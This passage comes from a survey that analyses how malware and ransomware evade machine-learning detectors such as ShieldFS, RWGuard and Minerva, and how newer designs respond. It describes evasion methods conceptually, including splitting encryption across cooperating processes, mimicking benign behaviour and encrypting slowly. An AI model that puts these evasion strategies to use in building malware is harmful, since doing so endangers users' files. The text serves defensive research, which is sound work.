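| Random forest | 88% | 89% |
| Laplacian SVM | 88% | 89% |
| Linear SVM | 85% | 89% |
| RBF SVM | 75% | 87% |

This is probably because most new malware is made by slightly changing older malware, and some of those changes resemble the artificial ones. The linear and RBF SVMs gained the most here, although retraining had barely helped them against the deliberate attack. These tests contained only malicious files, so they don't measure the false-positive rate for the later period.

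### Measuring the overlap

To find out whether the attack had made malware resemble benign files, Maiorca and colleagues used the Bhattacharyya coefficient, a measure of how far two probability distributions overlap:

BC = ∫ √(p_b(x) p_m(x)) dx

Here p_b and p_m are the distributions of feature vectors among benign and malicious files, respectively. The coefficient is 0 if the two classes share no vectors and 1 if their distributions are identical. If there are only a few possible vectors, the integral becomes a sum. In the mixed case of the invented example, all benign files and 60% of the malware have the value A, so BC = √(1 × 0.6) = 0.77. The value C contributes nothing because no benign file has it.

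When the two classes are equally common, the Bayes error can be no higher than half of BC. In the mixed case the ceiling is 0.39, while the true Bayes error is 0.3. The 2017 version compared the ceilings before and after the attack:

m = ½BC_att − ½BC

BC_att is the coefficient after the attack. If an attack turned two completely separate classes into identical ones, m would be 0.5.

| Changes per file | m, original classifier | m, retrained classifier |
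|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.045 | 0.081 |
| 100 | 0.076 | 0.131 |

The measured overlap rose with the number of changes and rose further when the attack targeted a retrained classifier. The group concluded that the malware was gradually converging on the benign files. However, even the highest value is only about a quarter of the maximum possible, so the table does not support calling the two classes indistinguishable.

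Another difficulty with m is that the group estimated the overlap by assuming that each class followed a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve extended to many features, and that both classes had the same spread in every direction. The formula then reduces to BC = exp(−d²/8σ²), where d is the distance between the average benign and malicious vectors, and σ is the standard deviation. The result therefore depends only on how far apart the averages are, whatever the shape of the real data.

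This can make blind-spot evasion look like mimicry. For example, the three invented values could lie on a scale with A at 0, C at 5 and B at 10, and σ could be 2.5. When all the malware moves from B to C, it still shares no value with any benign file, so the Bayes error stays at 0. But the average malicious value is now closer to the benign average, and the formula gives m = 0.24, which is higher than any value the group measured. The rise in m in 2017 is therefore compatible with either growing overlap or malware moving into empty space nearer to the benign files.

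For the 2020 version, the group estimated the overlap differently. They first reduced the data to two dimensions with linear discriminant analysis, a method for finding the view in which labelled groups are furthest apart, and then calculated BC for the Laplacian SVM with 50 changes per file. BC was 0.05 before the attack, 0.01 after an attack on the original classifier and 0.04 after an attack on the retrained one. By the 2017 formula, m would be −0.02 for the original classifier and −0.005 for the retrained one.

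Maiorca and colleagues called the fall surprising and concluded that both attacks had put the malware in blind spots, "without mimicking the characteristics of the benign distribution". The estimate has a weakness, because searching more than 4,000 features for separation may turn up some that would not hold for new files. The two versions also used different features and classifiers, so the reason for the reversal is unclear.

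In both versions, however, malware altered to evade a retrained classifier overlapped more with benign files than malware altered to evade the original one. One would expect this if retraining closes the easier blind spots and forces the attacker closer to benign values.

### Vulnerable in principle

Despite the fall in overlap, the 2020 version still concludes that the features are vulnerable and that a secure detector needs additional ones. Its argument now rests on what an attacker could do. None of the features is likely to appear much more often in malware than in benign files, and an attacker can add tags and code references at will, so they could in principle make a malicious file with the same feature vector as a benign one.

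The experiment did not test this, because the search was designed to lower the score, and a low score does not require complete imitation. An attacker who can only add content can make a given piece of malware match only those benign files that already have at least as many of every counted item. The group observed that benign files tend to contain many more tags of the same type, which makes such matches more plausible, but it did not show how much of the malware could match common benign files on all the counts at once. The evidence for learning vulnerability in the Flash detector is therefore stronger than that for feature vulnerability.

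Maiorca and colleagues recommended that future detectors use features that are characteristic of malicious behaviour and hard to imitate, such as an API call that is suspicious only after certain other calls or with certain parameters. A related approach uses features that malware cannot remove. Such changes have been slow to reach static detection. *More Is Never Less* (2026) notes that training methods and feature selection in one line of detectors have changed for over a decade, but the basic encoding has mostly remained a list of which known items a file contains.

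Static counts are also unusually easy to inflate, because they include content that has no effect when the file runs. A behavioural detector counts only actions that a program performs, so an attacker has to change what the malware does while it runs to change those counts. The Flash experiment does not measure how difficult that is.

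## Ransomware detectors that judge one process at a time

Ransomware looked especially hard to disguise from a behavioural detector because the detector counts the very actions that make up the attack. The malware has to find and encrypt the victim's files before anyone notices. De Gaspari and colleagues called it "a low-hanging fruit for behavioral detection" and chose it as their test case for that reason. They concentrated on ShieldFS and RWGuard, two research detectors that use random forests to judge each process separately.

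### The six features of ShieldFS

For *ShieldFS*, Continella, Guagnelli and colleagues (2016) first recorded what ordinary programs do to files. They installed a logger on the Windows computers that eleven volunteers used every day, and in about a month it collected more than 1.7 billion low-level file requests from 2,245 applications. For comparison, they ran 383 working ransomware samples from five families for 90 minutes each on virtual machines (simulated computers) stocked with realistic documents and pictures. ShieldFS reduces such records to six features for each process.

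| Feature | What it measures | Why ransomware stands out |
|---|---|---|
| Folder listings | Number of listings, relative to the number of folders on the machine | It searches the disk for files to encrypt |
| Files read | Share of the machine's files | It must read a file before encrypting it |
| Files written | Share of the machine's files | It writes more than most programs do |
| Files renamed | Share of the machine's files | It often adds a new extension to each name |
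| File-type coverage | Files accessed, as a share of all files with the same extensions | It tries to reach every file of the types it targets |
| Write entropy | Average unpredictability of the data written, from 0 to 1 | Encrypted data looks random |

In these recordings, average write entropy was 0.88 for ransomware and 0.48 for benign processes. But compressed data also looks random, so harmless software can have high write entropy. The file compressor WinRAR ran on four of the volunteers' machines, and ShieldFS classified it correctly because its other features looked benign. The combination of activities is a better indicator of ransomware. All 383 ransomware samples listed folders and read, wrote and renamed files, whereas De Gaspari and colleagues found that only about 19% of benign processes did all four.

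Some versions of a ransomware family called Critroni handled files in a way that distorted the counts used as features, so Continella and colleagues redefined the counts to reflect the net effect on each file. This solved the problem without changing the type of classifier.

### Votes and checkpoints

ShieldFS passes the six values to a random forest of 100 trees. Each tree votes +1 for malicious or −1 for benign, and the sum is the process's score. If 60 trees vote malicious and 40 vote benign, the score is +20 and the forest labels the process malicious.

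The detector judges each process while it runs, at up to 28 checkpoints set by the share of the machine's files that the process has accessed, from 0.1% to 100%. A process that works slowly therefore reaches the same checkpoints later.

At each checkpoint, separate forests examine different stretches of the process's history. The short stretches are meant to catch malware that injects its code into a running program, such as Windows Explorer. Hours of ordinary activity would dilute a sudden burst of encryption in the full record, but the burst would stand out among the latest requests.

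ShieldFS normally raises the alarm when the forests for one length of history return three malicious verdicts in a row. In a 2017 white paper on the system, Continella, Guagnelli and colleagues reported that this rule caught all the ransomware in tests on held-out data, with a false-positive rate of 0.038%. The rate was 0.208% when a single malicious verdict was enough to raise the alarm.

The detector also caught 298 of 305 newer samples (97.7%), with no false positives. About two-thirds of the 305 came from families absent from the training data. The seven it missed encrypted fewer than 30 files, and ShieldFS could restore those too, because it keeps temporary copies of files that a process modifies. None of these tests involved ransomware designed to evade ShieldFS.

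### A system-wide model for doubtful cases

Continella and colleagues knew that malware could spread its work over several processes, so they trained a second model that treats the whole machine as one large process and adds up the file activity of all its processes. They expected it to be good at catching such malware but to raise more false alarms, since a machine may be running a backup, an update and a file search at the same time. To measure this, they left one volunteer's machine at a time out of the training data and tested the models on it.

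| Machine left out | False positives, per-process model | False positives, system-wide model | False positives, both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53% | 23.26% | 0.27% |
| 4 | 0% | 1.20% | 0% |
| 5 | 0.22% | 45.45% | 0.15% |
| 6 | 0% | 4.76% | 0% |
| 7 | 0% | 88.89% | 0% |
| The other six | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Some of the system-wide percentages may rest on few cases, since eight errors in nine decisions would give 88.89%. Still, a detector that mistook normal use for ransomware that often on some machines would be unusable there. ShieldFS therefore consults the system-wide model only when the per-process trees split exactly 50 to 50. If 49 trees vote malicious and 51 vote benign, the process passes without that check. Among the 305 newer samples, ShieldFS needed the system-wide model once.

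The combined false-positive rate is lower than that of the per-process model alone, so this arrangement works well as a tie-breaker, but it offers little protection against processes that each look clearly benign. In the white paper, Continella and colleagues listed mimicry and malware spread over many processes as possible weaknesses. They thought an attacker would struggle to learn the necessary feature values, and that the system-wide model would partly compensate.

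### RWGuard's chain of checks

RWGuard (2018) has a simpler behavioural classifier. A single random forest classifies each process using eight counts of low-level operations that read, write, open and close files, taken over a three-second sliding window.

If the forest classifies a process as suspicious, a second component compares the files' content, size, type and entropy before and after the process wrote to them. A third component then checks whether the encryption might be legitimate, since users sometimes encrypt their own files. RWGuard flags the process only if all three components indicate ransomware. It also monitors decoy files, which no legitimate program should touch, and monitors calls to Windows' encryption functions.

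RWGuard's developers tested it on 14 ransomware families and reported no missed ransomware and a false-positive rate of about 0.1%. However, *ranDecepter* (2025), which presents a competing system, reports that an average of 288 files were lost before RWGuard detected the ransomware, and attributes this partly to RWGuard's coarse behavioural measurements.

The order of the checks matters more for evasion. RWGuard's second component measures damage to files, and ShieldFS's second model measures activity across the machine, but neither is used unless the per-process classifier's result leaves doubt about a process.

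### Detection falls to zero

De Gaspari and colleagues tested both detectors with the ShieldFS group's data. They trained on 341 ransomware samples and kept the other 42 for testing. They also trained on 2,074 benign applications from ten machines and tested on 171 from an eleventh. They could not obtain the ShieldFS code because of patent issues, so they rebuilt its classifier from the published description and asked its developers about unclear points. Their version reached an average accuracy of 98.6%.

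They then split the ransomware's work among several cooperating processes, so that each looked ordinary to the detector. They tried increasingly good disguises. A cruder one made each process look unlike the ransomware in the training data. A better one, mimicry, kept each process close to the average behaviour of benign software on selected features.

| Detector | Ordinary ransomware | Cruder disguise | Mimicry |
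|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldFS (re-implemented) | 98.6% | 0% | 0% |
| RWGuard | 99.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Commercial product | Not reported | Missed | Missed |

The group first simulated the disguises on recorded traces, then built a working prototype and ran it on a virtual machine with 33,625 files. The prototype encrypted all of them without triggering any of the three detectors. It therefore meets the condition that Pierazzi and colleagues set for a real evasion, which the attack on Flash vectors met only in part.

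The prototype imitated benign behaviour from the ShieldFS data, yet it also evaded RWGuard, which was trained on different data. It evaded the commercial product, Malwarebytes Anti-Ransomware, even though the group did not know which features it used. Keeping the training data or the classifier secret would therefore have offered little protection. However, the commercial test involved only a beta version of one product on one virtual machine. The group informed the company before publication and did not release the prototype.

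In the master's thesis *Detecting Evasive Multiprocess Ransomware*, supervised by a member of the group, LaPointe (2021) repeated some of the experiments with the original study's data and code. The rebuilt ShieldFS again missed the prototype when set to require at least two malicious verdicts in a row, which implies that at least one forest raised an isolated alarm. A detector that acted on single verdicts would have caught the prototype, but by the ShieldFS developers' figures it would also have raised more than five times as many false alarms.

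The fall from nearly 100% to zero does not look like chance, but the small test set makes the zero imprecise. A detector that caught 7% of disguised samples in the long run would still miss all of a random set of 42 about one time in twenty. The samples were also related, since three families supplied 94% of the full collection. The benign recordings came from real computers, while the ransomware ran on virtual ones with simulated users. LaPointe examined that simulated activity and identified a shortcoming in the ransomware data, so part of the detectors' original accuracy may reflect the setting in which the samples ran.

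### Retraining on the cruder disguise

In 2022 the group published an extended version of the study with a retraining experiment. They kept the ShieldFS features and its arrangement of random forests, but added ransomware with the cruder disguise to the training data. They trained one classifier on the full range of disguise strengths used in the test, and another on only the mild ones, to see whether it could recognise stronger disguises it hadn't been trained on.

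| Strength of the disguise | Original classifier | Retrained on all strengths | Retrained on mild versions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Falls to 0% | About 97% or more | 100% |
| Stronger | 0% | About 97% or more | 92% |
| Strongest | 0% | About 97% or more | About 86% |

Only the training data had changed, so the original failure was largely a learning vulnerability. The cruder disguise had made the ransomware less like the malicious training examples without making it resemble most benign processes, so the training data covered its behaviour poorly. The group likewise attributed the fall in detection to missing training examples, not to an intrinsic limit of behavioural models.

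The results for the classifier trained only on mild versions support this explanation. Detection declined gradually as the disguises got stronger, whereas forests that had merely memorised particular feature vectors should have done badly on the stronger ones. Retraining also helped these forests much more than it helped the random forest in the Flash study, where the attacker could search for a way around each new version. De Gaspari and his co-workers did not redesign the cruder disguise to evade the retrained forests, so the 97% does not measure resistance to an attacker who adapts.

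The group also scored their evasion and retraining tests on ransomware processes alone and reported no false-positive rate for the retrained classifier. Some benign processes in the survey had similarly limited patterns of activity, so a forest trained to flag such patterns may flag those processes too. If false alarms did stay low, feature vulnerability can explain at most the few per cent of disguised ransomware that the retrained classifier still missed.

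### Whether a better classifier would suffice

In a short discussion of countermeasures, De Gaspari and colleagues "posit" that current behavioural detectors suffer from feature vulnerability, meaning that an attacker can produce malicious behaviour that looks "feature-wise, exactly like benign behavior". They infer that "increasing the sophistication of the classifier without rethinking the features, may not suffice". The 2022 version repeats the passage unchanged, although by then they had shown that retraining works against the cruder disguise. The claim therefore depends mainly on mimicry, and it remains a hypothesis because they did not measure how far the feature values of mimicry processes and benign processes overlapped.

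They matched averages, and two groups can have the same average without sharing a single value. Suppose that half of all benign processes read 2 files and the other half read 18, while every disguised process reads 10. Both groups read 10 files on average, but no benign process reads 10. A classifier could flag every disguised process without a false alarm, so the Bayes error would be zero. The Gaussian formula from the 2017 Flash study, which compares only averages, would indicate complete overlap.

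It also matters which features the group modelled. In the simulated attack on ShieldFS, it modelled the main file operations and the number of files accessed, but not write entropy, which differed considerably between ransomware and benign processes. Write entropy may have left a clue in the vectors that the original forests had not learned to use on its own. The case for feature vulnerability is stronger for RWGuard, because the group modelled all eight features of the behavioural classifier, although again only on average.

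We can't tell from the detection rate of zero whether the features or the classifier were at fault, since the cruder disguise also brought detection to zero and retraining fixed most of that failure. The obvious next step would have been to train a classifier on mimicry samples and measure how many new ones it caught at a fixed false-positive rate, but the group retrained only on the cruder disguise. If the classifier had flagged new mimicry samples no more often than benign processes, that would have been good evidence that the features were at fault, especially if several types of classifier had failed in the same way.

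They nevertheless had reason to expect mimicry to be harder to detect, since it aims to remove the differences that retraining relies on. Hitaj, Pagnotta and colleagues (2023) make the same distinction in *Minerva*, a later study by much of the same team. They say that adversarial training can mitigate the cruder disguise, but that mimicry is "fundamentally hard to detect" because of what it is designed to do. How completely an attack achieves that purpose has to be measured.

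The 2022 version acknowledges several practical limits on mimicry. The attacker must imitate at least some of the features the detector uses. An attacker who does not know the detector may have to consider many features, and matching more of them requires a more detailed model of benign behaviour. A model built from too little data may also differ from the software on the victim's machine. These limits suggest that adding features could make mimicry harder, even if each one can be imitated separately.

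The researchers also believed the same principle would apply to other malware, because many behavioural detectors group system calls by process, but they tested it only on ransomware. Malware whose steps depend more closely on one another might be harder to spread over several processes, although the researchers expected attackers to have considerable freedom with such malware too.

Even if per-process vectors overlapped completely, detectors would not necessarily need new kinds of measurement. A detector loses information when it keeps separate totals for processes that work together, as happened with the backup program whose two processes each looked unlike a backup. ShieldFS's system-wide model recovers some of that information with the same six features, because splitting the work among processes does not reduce the total number of files the ransomware must encrypt. But the system-wide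 totals also include the activity of every other program, which is why the model raised so many false alarms on some of the volunteers' machines.

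## Ransomware detectors that look beyond the single process

Cooperating ransomware processes can each look harmless, but the files still end up encrypted. Hitaj and colleagues therefore designed the detector Minerva to add up activity by file instead of by process, so each feature vector covers everything done to one file, whichever processes did it. Much of the team had worked on the mimicry attack and had concluded from it that detectors need different features. Minerva and three other redesigns from 2025 and 2026 show how far different features help.

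### Adding up activity by file

If five processes each overwrite a fifth of a file with encrypted data, a per-process detector computes five vectors, each showing a small change to one file. Minerva computes a single vector for the file, which shows that five processes replaced all of it. If ten processes shared the work, each would look even less suspicious to the per-process detector, but Minerva would still record a complete overwrite, and its count of processes would double.

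A single file is a much narrower unit of analysis than the whole machine, the unit ShieldFS used in its system-wide model. In the recordings Hitaj and colleagues examined, benign processes almost never worked on the same file within the same second.

Minerva computes seven features for each file.

| Feature | What it measures | How ransomware tends to differ |
|---|---|---|
| Read entropy | Average unpredictability of the data read | It is usually lower than the entropy of the data written |
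| Write entropy | Average unpredictability of the data written | Encrypted data looks random |
| Read ratio | Share of the file read | Ransomware often reads whole files, but so do many benign programs |
| Write ratio | Share of the file overwritten | Ransomware replaces most or all of a file, while benign programs usually change small parts |
| Read/write ratio | Balance between reading and writing | Cooperating processes may write to a file long after reading it |
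| Number of processes | Processes that read or wrote the file | Cooperating processes raise the count |
| Number of operations | Reads and writes | Most ransomware makes many small ones |

Minerva calculates these values over five time windows, from a quarter of a second to four seconds, and gives each window length its own neural network. The longer windows are meant to catch ransomware that works slowly. When one network flags a file in two consecutive windows, Minerva treats every process that used the file during that time as ransomware. To save work, it monitors only the folders where users keep their own files.

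Hitaj and colleagues designed Minerva on the assumption that ransomware has to overwrite large parts of many files quickly. They also chose features that constrain one another. For example, an attacker can lower the average write entropy by adding data that is less random, but this takes extra operations, which Minerva also counts.

### How hard the group tested Minerva

The group trained and tested with the ShieldFS recordings, 43 ransomware samples from 2023 to 2025, and 30 samples that split their work among processes. It also built three ransomware families designed to evade Minerva. The detection rates below are percentages of attacked files. If the group had counted ransomware samples instead, a detector that raised the alarm only at the last file each sample attacked would have scored 100%.

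| Ransomware | Attacked files detected |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, from the ShieldFS recordings | 99.23% |
| Ordinary, 2023 to 2025 | 99.70% |
| Cooperating processes | 99.98% |
| Variants left out of training | 99.07% |
| Built to evade Minerva: altered entropy | 99.93% |
| Built to evade Minerva: slower encryption | 99.94% |
| Built to evade Minerva: fewer, larger operations | 98.16% |

Minerva usually took about half a second to detect an attack, and 1.8 seconds on average when the ransomware encrypted slowly. In half a second, typical modern ransomware can encrypt 19 files, and the fastest can encrypt about 130. Unlike ShieldFS, Minerva does not restore encrypted files. It slowed disk operations by 6.8% on average.

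False alarms are a larger problem. Minerva wrongly flagged 2.75% of the files that ransomware had not touched, and each alarm would stop all the processes using the file. The individual networks had lower rates, between 1.1% and 1.7%, but Minerva flags a file if any one of them raises an alarm. These rates are not comparable with ShieldFS's much lower rate, which counted processes rather than files.

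Two of the tests were easier than they sound. For the test on unseen ransomware, Hitaj and colleagues removed a random tenth of the variants from the training data, so close relatives could remain. For the evasion tests, they trained Minerva on two of the versions with altered entropy, but on none from the other two families. They designed these attacks by hand around particular features and also tried some combinations. An automated search, like the one in the Flash study, might have found weaknesses they did not anticipate. They acknowledge that ransomware might still evade Minerva by coordinating its activity with benign programs.

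The training data also makes the result for cooperating processes harder to interpret. The group compares Minerva's 99.98% with 0% for ShieldFS and RWGuard, but those two detectors were trained without such ransomware, while Minerva's training data included every disguise from the earlier study, including mimicry. Retraining alone had already fixed most of a per-process detector's failure against the cruder disguise. The result shows that Minerva's features can separate these samples from benign activity, but not how much of the improvement comes from the features rather than the training data.

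### Repetition and the content of files

Some ransomware disguises itself by copying the file activity of a particular benign program, such as a word processor. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, in *ERW-Radar* (2025), looked for a pattern that this disguise would not hide. They reasoned that an attacker prepares a limited number of disguises in advance, so ransomware with thousands of files to encrypt has to reuse them. Its disk activity should therefore repeat over time, even if each short stretch looks ordinary.

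The behaviour detector, one of ERW-Radar's two parts, records eight types of file operation across all processes, with their times and the amounts of data involved. It uses a modified transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to compare recent activity with a longer history. A close match indicates repetition. Because the comparison covers several processes, it can connect those that take turns at different stages of the encryption.

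Harmless programs can be repetitive too, and a file compressor is an obvious case. The second part of ERW-Radar therefore examines the contents of new and recently changed files, normally while the disk is idle. One of its measurements is the chi-squared statistic, which compares how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs with what one would expect if all were equally common:

χ² = Σ (Nᵢ − L/256)² / (L/256)

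Here L is the number of bytes examined and Nᵢ is the number of times that value i occurs. In 2,560 random bytes, each value should occur about ten times, and χ² averages 255. If a text of that length used only 64 values, each 40 times, χ² would be 7,680. Compressed data is harder to distinguish from random data because its values are also spread fairly evenly. ERW-Radar therefore passes the full distribution of byte values to a random forest along with χ².

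Zhao and colleagues tested the system on 778 ordinary ransomware samples and 132 disguised ones. Of these, 115 encrypted intermittently, 10 imitated benign programs and 7 split their work among processes. The behaviour detector scored 96.18% on the disguised samples. The group calls this figure accuracy, but it equals the average of the detection rates for the three kinds of disguise, so the 10 imitators count as much as the 115 intermittent samples.

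During a week of ordinary use on ten machines, the behaviour detector wrongly flagged 5.36% of the activity it examined and raised 173 false alarms. Adding the content checks cut these to 17 and also caught the ransomware that the behaviour detector had missed, so the combined system is much better than its headline figures suggest. However, the group describes dividing the recorded activity, not the samples, into training and test data, so parts of the same run may have ended up in both. That would make the test easier, especially for a detector that looks for repetition.

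The group also attacked its own system. New disguises and interference from other programs lowered the behaviour detector's accuracy by only one or two percentage points. When the ransomware worked much more slowly, accuracy fell by about 30 points because too few repetitions occurred in the period the detector examined. The content checks can still find the encrypted files, but they may run only after a delay. Zhao and colleagues leave extremely slow encryption out of scope because they consider it harmless.

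On average, ERW-Radar used about 5% of the processor and 4% of memory. Disguised ransomware encrypted about three files before the behaviour detector caught it.

### Encryption and disk activity at the same time

Ransomware has to do some computing for every file it encrypts, so its processor use should rise and fall with its disk use. Guo, Hou and colleagues (2025) base their detector, RansomRadar, on this idea in *Ransomware Detection through Temporal Correlation between Encryption and I/O Behavior*. I/O, or input/output, here means reading and writing files.

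Detectors have often recognised encryption by calls to Windows' built-in encryption functions, but Guo and colleagues cite research showing that only about 6% of ransomware uses them. RansomRadar instead uses hardware performance counters in the processor, which count events such as executed instructions and failed attempts to find data in fast memory. Encryption repeats short loops on the same areas of memory, so the processor predicts its next steps unusually well and rarely has to fetch data from slower memory. These effects appear even if attackers write their own encryption code.

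RansomRadar detects ransomware in two stages. First, a classifier compares the counter readings from each process with those of known encryption programs and ordinary software. If a process seems to be encrypting, a neural network examines its processor and disk activity in steps of a tenth of a second. RansomRadar labels the process as ransomware if processor and disk activity rise and fall together.

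Two ordinary programs illustrate why the detector needs both stages. Firefox encrypts web traffic, so the first stage flags it, but its encryption bears little relation to its file activity, and the second stage rules it out. TextCrawler, a program that searches and replaces text in many files, shows a strong link between processor and disk activity. The second stage alone would flag it as ransomware, but the first detects no encryption. Among 1,266 benign processes recorded on three machines, the first stage flagged 16.43%, and only 2.68% remained flagged after the second.

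RansomRadar detected all 411 ransomware samples, which came from 89 families. When Guo and colleagues left one whole family at a time out of the training data, it still detected 99.76%. This is a stricter test of detecting new ransomware than Minerva's, which removed only individual variants.

The samples provide less evidence about evasion, though, because ShieldFS also detected all 411 in the same comparison, although with more false alarms. The collection therefore did not contain the kind of disguise that had defeated ShieldFS. The group examined one imitating program separately and found that its processor and disk activity were still correlated. RansomRadar uses a new kind of measurement but still judges each process by itself, and the group did not test it on cooperating processes. There is little evidence that the new measurement would be enough against mimicry.

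Guo and colleagues say that ransomware might weaken the signal by disguising the pattern of its instructions or by separating encryption from disk activity in time. They expect both to be difficult, but did not build ransomware to try them. RansomRadar lowered disk speed by about 13% and slowed encryption programs by 9%, so it reduces performance more than Minerva does.

### Checking the files from outside the machine

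All three detectors need a trustworthy record of what happened on the computer. Kim, Hong and Mannan (2026), in *Rhea*, consider ransomware that has full control of the operating system and can therefore switch off the monitoring software or falsify its records. A detector could instead monitor disk requests from below the operating system, where the attacker has less influence, but it would have to sort through an enormous number of them, and the attacker could mix malicious requests with ordinary ones. *Rhea* therefore ignores activity and examines only the resulting files.

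They also distrust entropy and similar statistics, because an attacker can ruin a file by encrypting small, scattered parts of it, and statistics on short pieces of data are unreliable. Entropy can reach 8 bits per byte in a long random file, but 32 bytes can contain at most 32 different values, so their entropy can't exceed 5 bits per byte. At that length, encrypted, compressed and ordinary data are hard to tell apart. The attacker can also mix encrypted data with more regular data to lower the average entropy.

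Rhea is based instead on the assumption that encryption breaks the rules of a file's format. A text file, for example, has to follow an encoding such as UTF-8, which allows only certain sequences of bytes. About half of all byte values are valid characters by themselves, so one encrypted byte may pass by chance, but a long run of them almost never will. Rhea unpacks ZIP archives and checks what is inside. It does the same for Word, Excel and PowerPoint documents, which are ZIP archives of structured text and pictures. In PDF files, it decodes and checks each stream of data.

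The user's computer has to run as a virtual machine, and the software beneath it copies changed parts of the disk to a cloud server at set times, such as every night. A chi-squared test picks out suspicious regions, and the format checks show whether they are valid. The chi-squared test is unreliable by itself. In one simulated attack, it flagged all 80 encrypted blocks but also 32,957 harmless ones. The format checks then correctly sorted all 22 files in the simulation into encrypted and intact.

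In a larger simulation, Kim and colleagues encrypted small, scattered pieces of about 1,300 text, ZIP, Word and PDF files. The format checks detected nearly all the damage, while detectors based on entropy or chi-squared missed much more of it as the pieces got smaller. Even when the pieces were single bytes, the format checks recognised every damaged ZIP, Word and PDF file and 95% of the text files.

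The researchers also ran 78 real ransomware samples on 140 files, all of them text. Rhea found every encrypted file and raised no false alarms. However, the researchers copied the encrypted files out of a virtual machine and ran only the format checks on them, so they did not test the whole system against ransomware that was actively tampering with the operating system.

Rhea doesn't measure activity, so ransomware can't evade it by imitating benign activity, but it has other weaknesses. PDF and ZIP files may contain regions where the format allows almost any data, and Kim and colleagues accept that an attacker could exploit them. Their checks for pictures, sound and video rely on a list of known files, which cannot include a photograph the user has just edited. They did not measure how many false alarms this would cause in everyday use.

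Rhea's biggest drawback is delay. With nightly checks, ransomware could run all day before Rhea detected it, and the user would depend on the stored copies to recover the files. This makes Rhea closer to an intelligent backup system than to a detector that stops an attack in progress.

### Following information between processes

Another way to group cooperating processes is to record how they are connected. In a provenance graph, processes, files and network connections are points, with a link wherever information passes from one to another or one process starts another. In the backup example, the graph would link the three documents to the main process, the main process to the helper, and the helper to the archive. The detector could then classify the whole chain without including the web browser that happened to be running at the same time.

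Security researchers developed such detectors largely to catch intruders who remain in a network for weeks. A single action by such an intruder may look ordinary, but the graph can connect it with something suspicious that happened days earlier. To work against cooperating ransomware, the graph would have to contain some link between the processes, so the approach depends on their leaving one whenever they coordinate. They may not, because processes can communicate in ways that a monitor does not record.

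Speed is another difficulty. A detector that needs several minutes of history to interpret a graph may still be useful against an intruder who stays for weeks, but ransomware can encrypt thousands of files in those few minutes. If the detector uses a shorter history, the graph has fewer links.

Ordinary computers also vary a great deal in what they do. Many graph detectors are anomaly detectors, which suit a server that performs the same tasks every day. On a personal computer, installing a program or starting a new project can change the graph considerably. ShieldFS's system-wide model had similar trouble with the differences between users' machines. *On the Generalizability of Machine Learning-based Ransomware Detection in Block Storage* (2024) noted that it was still unclear how changing workloads affect detectors that watch a storage device.

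Goyal and colleagues showed in *Sometimes, You Aren’t What You Do* (2023) that mimicry can also mislead graph detectors. *MirGuard* (2025), which proposes a defence, found only a few studies that had examined such manipulation, and those only briefly. It also questions whether adversarial training would solve the problem, because examples of real intrusions are scarce and the next attack may differ from them. Joining processes into a graph gives the classifier more information, but the attacker may be able to influence that information too.

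### Features or classifier

None of these studies cleanly isolates the effect of new features. Minerva changed the features, the unit of analysis, the classifier and the training data at once. Rhea uses fixed rules for its final decision, whereas the older detectors used a trained classifier. Guo and colleagues did the reverse of the experiment needed, trying four types of classifier on the same measurements in RansomRadar's first stage. Accuracy ranged from 90.22% to 99.60%, and a simple decision tree came within 0.03 points of the best. But they tested only how well the classifiers recognised encryption in undisguised programs.

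The nearest thing to a controlled comparison comes from Zhao and colleagues, who tested several versions of ERW-Radar's behaviour detector on the same data.

| Measurements | Decision method | Imitating ransomware detected | Intermittent | Split among processes | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older counts and averages | Decision tree, modelled on ShieldFS | 47.58% | 77.96% | 80.31% | 8.92% |
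| Older counts and averages | ERW-Radar's comparison with past activity | 79.49% | 93.22% | 90.76% | 7.95% |
| Sequences of file operations | Standard transformer | 88.51% | 92.21% | 91.80% | 8.79% |
| Sequences of file operations | ERW-Radar's comparison with past activity | 95.23% | 97.00% | 96.31% | 5.36% |

Replacing the older measurements while keeping ERW-Radar's decision method raised detection of imitating ransomware by about 16 percentage points and reduced false positives, which supports the case for new features. But replacing the decision tree while keeping the older type of measurement raised detection by 32 points. A more sophisticated classifier did help here, though it still missed about a fifth of the imitating ransomware.

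Like the random forest in the Flash study, the decision tree flagged the disguised malware more often than benign activity (48% against 9%), so the features still reflected at least some of the difference between the two.

The comparison isn't perfect. Zhao and colleagues describe the older features they used in slightly different ways, so the first two rows may not match exactly. ERW-Radar's method also considers a longer history and several processes together, which changes the unit of analysis as well as the classifier. The versions ran at different false-positive rates, and the imitation results come from ten samples of one family.

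Hitaj and colleagues could have run a cleaner experiment with their existing recordings by training the same type of neural network twice, once on totals for each process and once on totals for each file. They could then have compared the two networks on new mimicry samples at the same false-positive rate. If the network trained on file totals had succeeded and the other had failed, the features would have explained the difference.

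## Neural networks that read sequences of API calls

Researchers who work with recorded API calls have come closer to such a comparison. They can test several classifiers on the same traces, or one classifier on several versions of the traces. Much of their work has replaced simple classifiers with deeper neural networks, which can relate calls hundreds of steps apart, whereas the system-call monitors of the 1990s compared only a few neighbouring calls at a time.

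### From a list of calls to a score

A neural network works with numbers, so it first converts each call into a short list of them. A recurrent network then processes the calls one by one and keeps a state, which is a running summary of everything so far:

h_t = f(h_{t−1}, x_t)

Here x_t is the t-th call, h_t is the network's state after that call, and f is a function whose parameters the network learns in training. A final layer turns the states into a score.

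In a much simplified example, the state is a single number that starts at 0. At each step the network halves it, then adds 1 for a read, 2 for a write or 4 for a connection. For the sequence "read, write, connect", the state becomes 1, then 2.5, then 5.25. For the reverse order, it becomes 4, then 4, then 3. A detector that only counted calls would give both sequences the same vector, (1, 1, 1).

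The halving also causes a problem. After ten more calls, less than a thousandth of the first call's contribution would remain. Most recurrent malware detectors therefore use long short-term memory (LSTM), which adds a separate memory c_t:

c_t = k_t c_{t−1} + a_t n_t

The new content from the current call is n_t. The factors k_t and a_t, both between 0 and 1, set how much old memory to keep and how much new content to add. Because the network recalculates these factors at every step, it can learn to keep information about an early call through a long run of unimportant ones. A bidirectional LSTM also processes the sequence backwards, so later calls can affect how it represents earlier ones.

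A transformer has no running state. It compares every call with every other call and describes each one by a weighted average over the whole sequence:

z_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j

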